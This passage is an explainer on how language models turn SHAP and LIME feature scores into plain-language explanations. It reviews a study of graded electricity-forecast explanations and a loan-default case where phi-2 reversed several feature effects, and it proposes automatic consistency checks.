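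People also differ in ways researchers don't expect. In the house-price experiment, men made larger errors than women and relied on the model less, and none of the other characteristics the researchers recorded could explain this. The experiment was not designed to study gender, so this finding is only a reason to report results separately for different groups of users.

### When a language model writes the explanation

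If users can't read a SHAP chart, a developer can have a language model describe the scores in plain English. This can make the scores easier to read, but it can't recover information they leave out. For example, if the scores don't show whether the bank requires both a job and a home or accepts either, any rule the description gives is made up.

Lukassen and colleagues measured how much the scores contribute to such texts. They had three language models write 660 explanations of electricity forecasts. Some prompts included SHAP scores, some included LIME scores, and others gave only the forecast, the feature values and the forecasting model's accuracy. Two language models then graded the texts from 1 to 5. The table shows the average grades for the three machine-learning models in the study.

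| Input to the writer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME scores | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| No scores | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Only relevance to experts improved significantly, and the scores accounted for 2% of the variation in that grade. Which language model wrote the text accounted for 50%. Texts by DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.66, and texts by the much smaller Llama-3-8B averaged 3.90.

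Lukassen and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME add only modest value. The figures are also a reason to doubt the grades. A writer without scores doesn't know which features moved the forecast and can only combine the feature values with general knowledge, such as that people use more electricity in winter. If such a text gets the same grade for lay users as one based on the scores, the grade probably reflects how well the text reads rather than how much it reveals about the model. Even the accuracy grade measures only whether a text matches the information its writer received.

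The study has other limits. All 660 texts concern the same three weeks in one French household. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the texts and was one of the two graders, so it may have favoured its own, although averaging the graders' marks reduces that risk. No people read the explanations, and Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations would help anyone make better decisions.

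In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) checked a language model's explanations against the feature scores they were based on. They trained a separate model on 32,581 loan applications to predict default and combined its SHAP and LIME scores. They gave phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the four highest-ranked features, the applicant's details and some facts about which features matter overall. They prompted it to describe in two or three sentences how the features changed the risk.

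Their example is a 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 who asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The model predicted a 94% probability of default.

| Feature | Combined score | What the score means | What the text said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | raises risk | nothing |
| Renting a home | positive | raises risk | raises risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | lowers risk | raises risk |
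| Income | −0.057 | lowers risk | raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | lowers risk | raises risk |

The text read well and gave the right overall level of risk, but it reversed three of the four effects it described. It also left out the loan amount, which was by far the most important reason and one that a lender in the United States would have to give. Age was not among the four features that phi-2 was supposed to describe.

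Pratama and Tseng suggest that associations phi-2 had already learned about credit overrode the scores. This could explain the output about the venture loan and perhaps the applicant's age. It doesn't explain the output about income, because the score agreed with the common belief that a high income is good, and phi-2's output contradicted both.

They also blame unstable scores, because the score for income had the same sign for only 53% of the applicants they examined, which they compare to a coin flip. But even in a perfectly stable linear model, a feature's SHAP score changes sign when the feature's value crosses its average, so a nearly even split isn't evidence of noise. The split does mean that a writer can't rely on a general rule about income and has to report the sign for each applicant.

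This is one case with one small model, and Pratama and Tseng say that it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The leading language models of 2026 are far more capable than phi-2 and may make fewer mistakes of this kind. The case does show that a strict prompt doesn't guarantee text that is faithful to the scores. Pratama and Tseng had taken the usual precautions, including keeping the list of features short and using settings that make the output repeatable, but the model still produced the same wrong text every time.

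They recommend that a program check each text before anyone reads it:

- Every feature that the text names must be among those supplied to the writer.
- The direction that the text gives for each feature must match the sign of its score.
- The text must mention the feature with the largest score.

If a text fails a check, the system should use a fixed template instead. Any of the three checks would have caught the text about the venture loan. But Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that these are only necessary conditions, and a text can pass all three and still claim more than the scores support. For example, "The size of the loan raised your risk, so you should ask for less" names a supplied feature, gives the right direction and mentions the feature with the largest score. The advice may still be wrong, and the bank can find out only by running the model again with a smaller loan.
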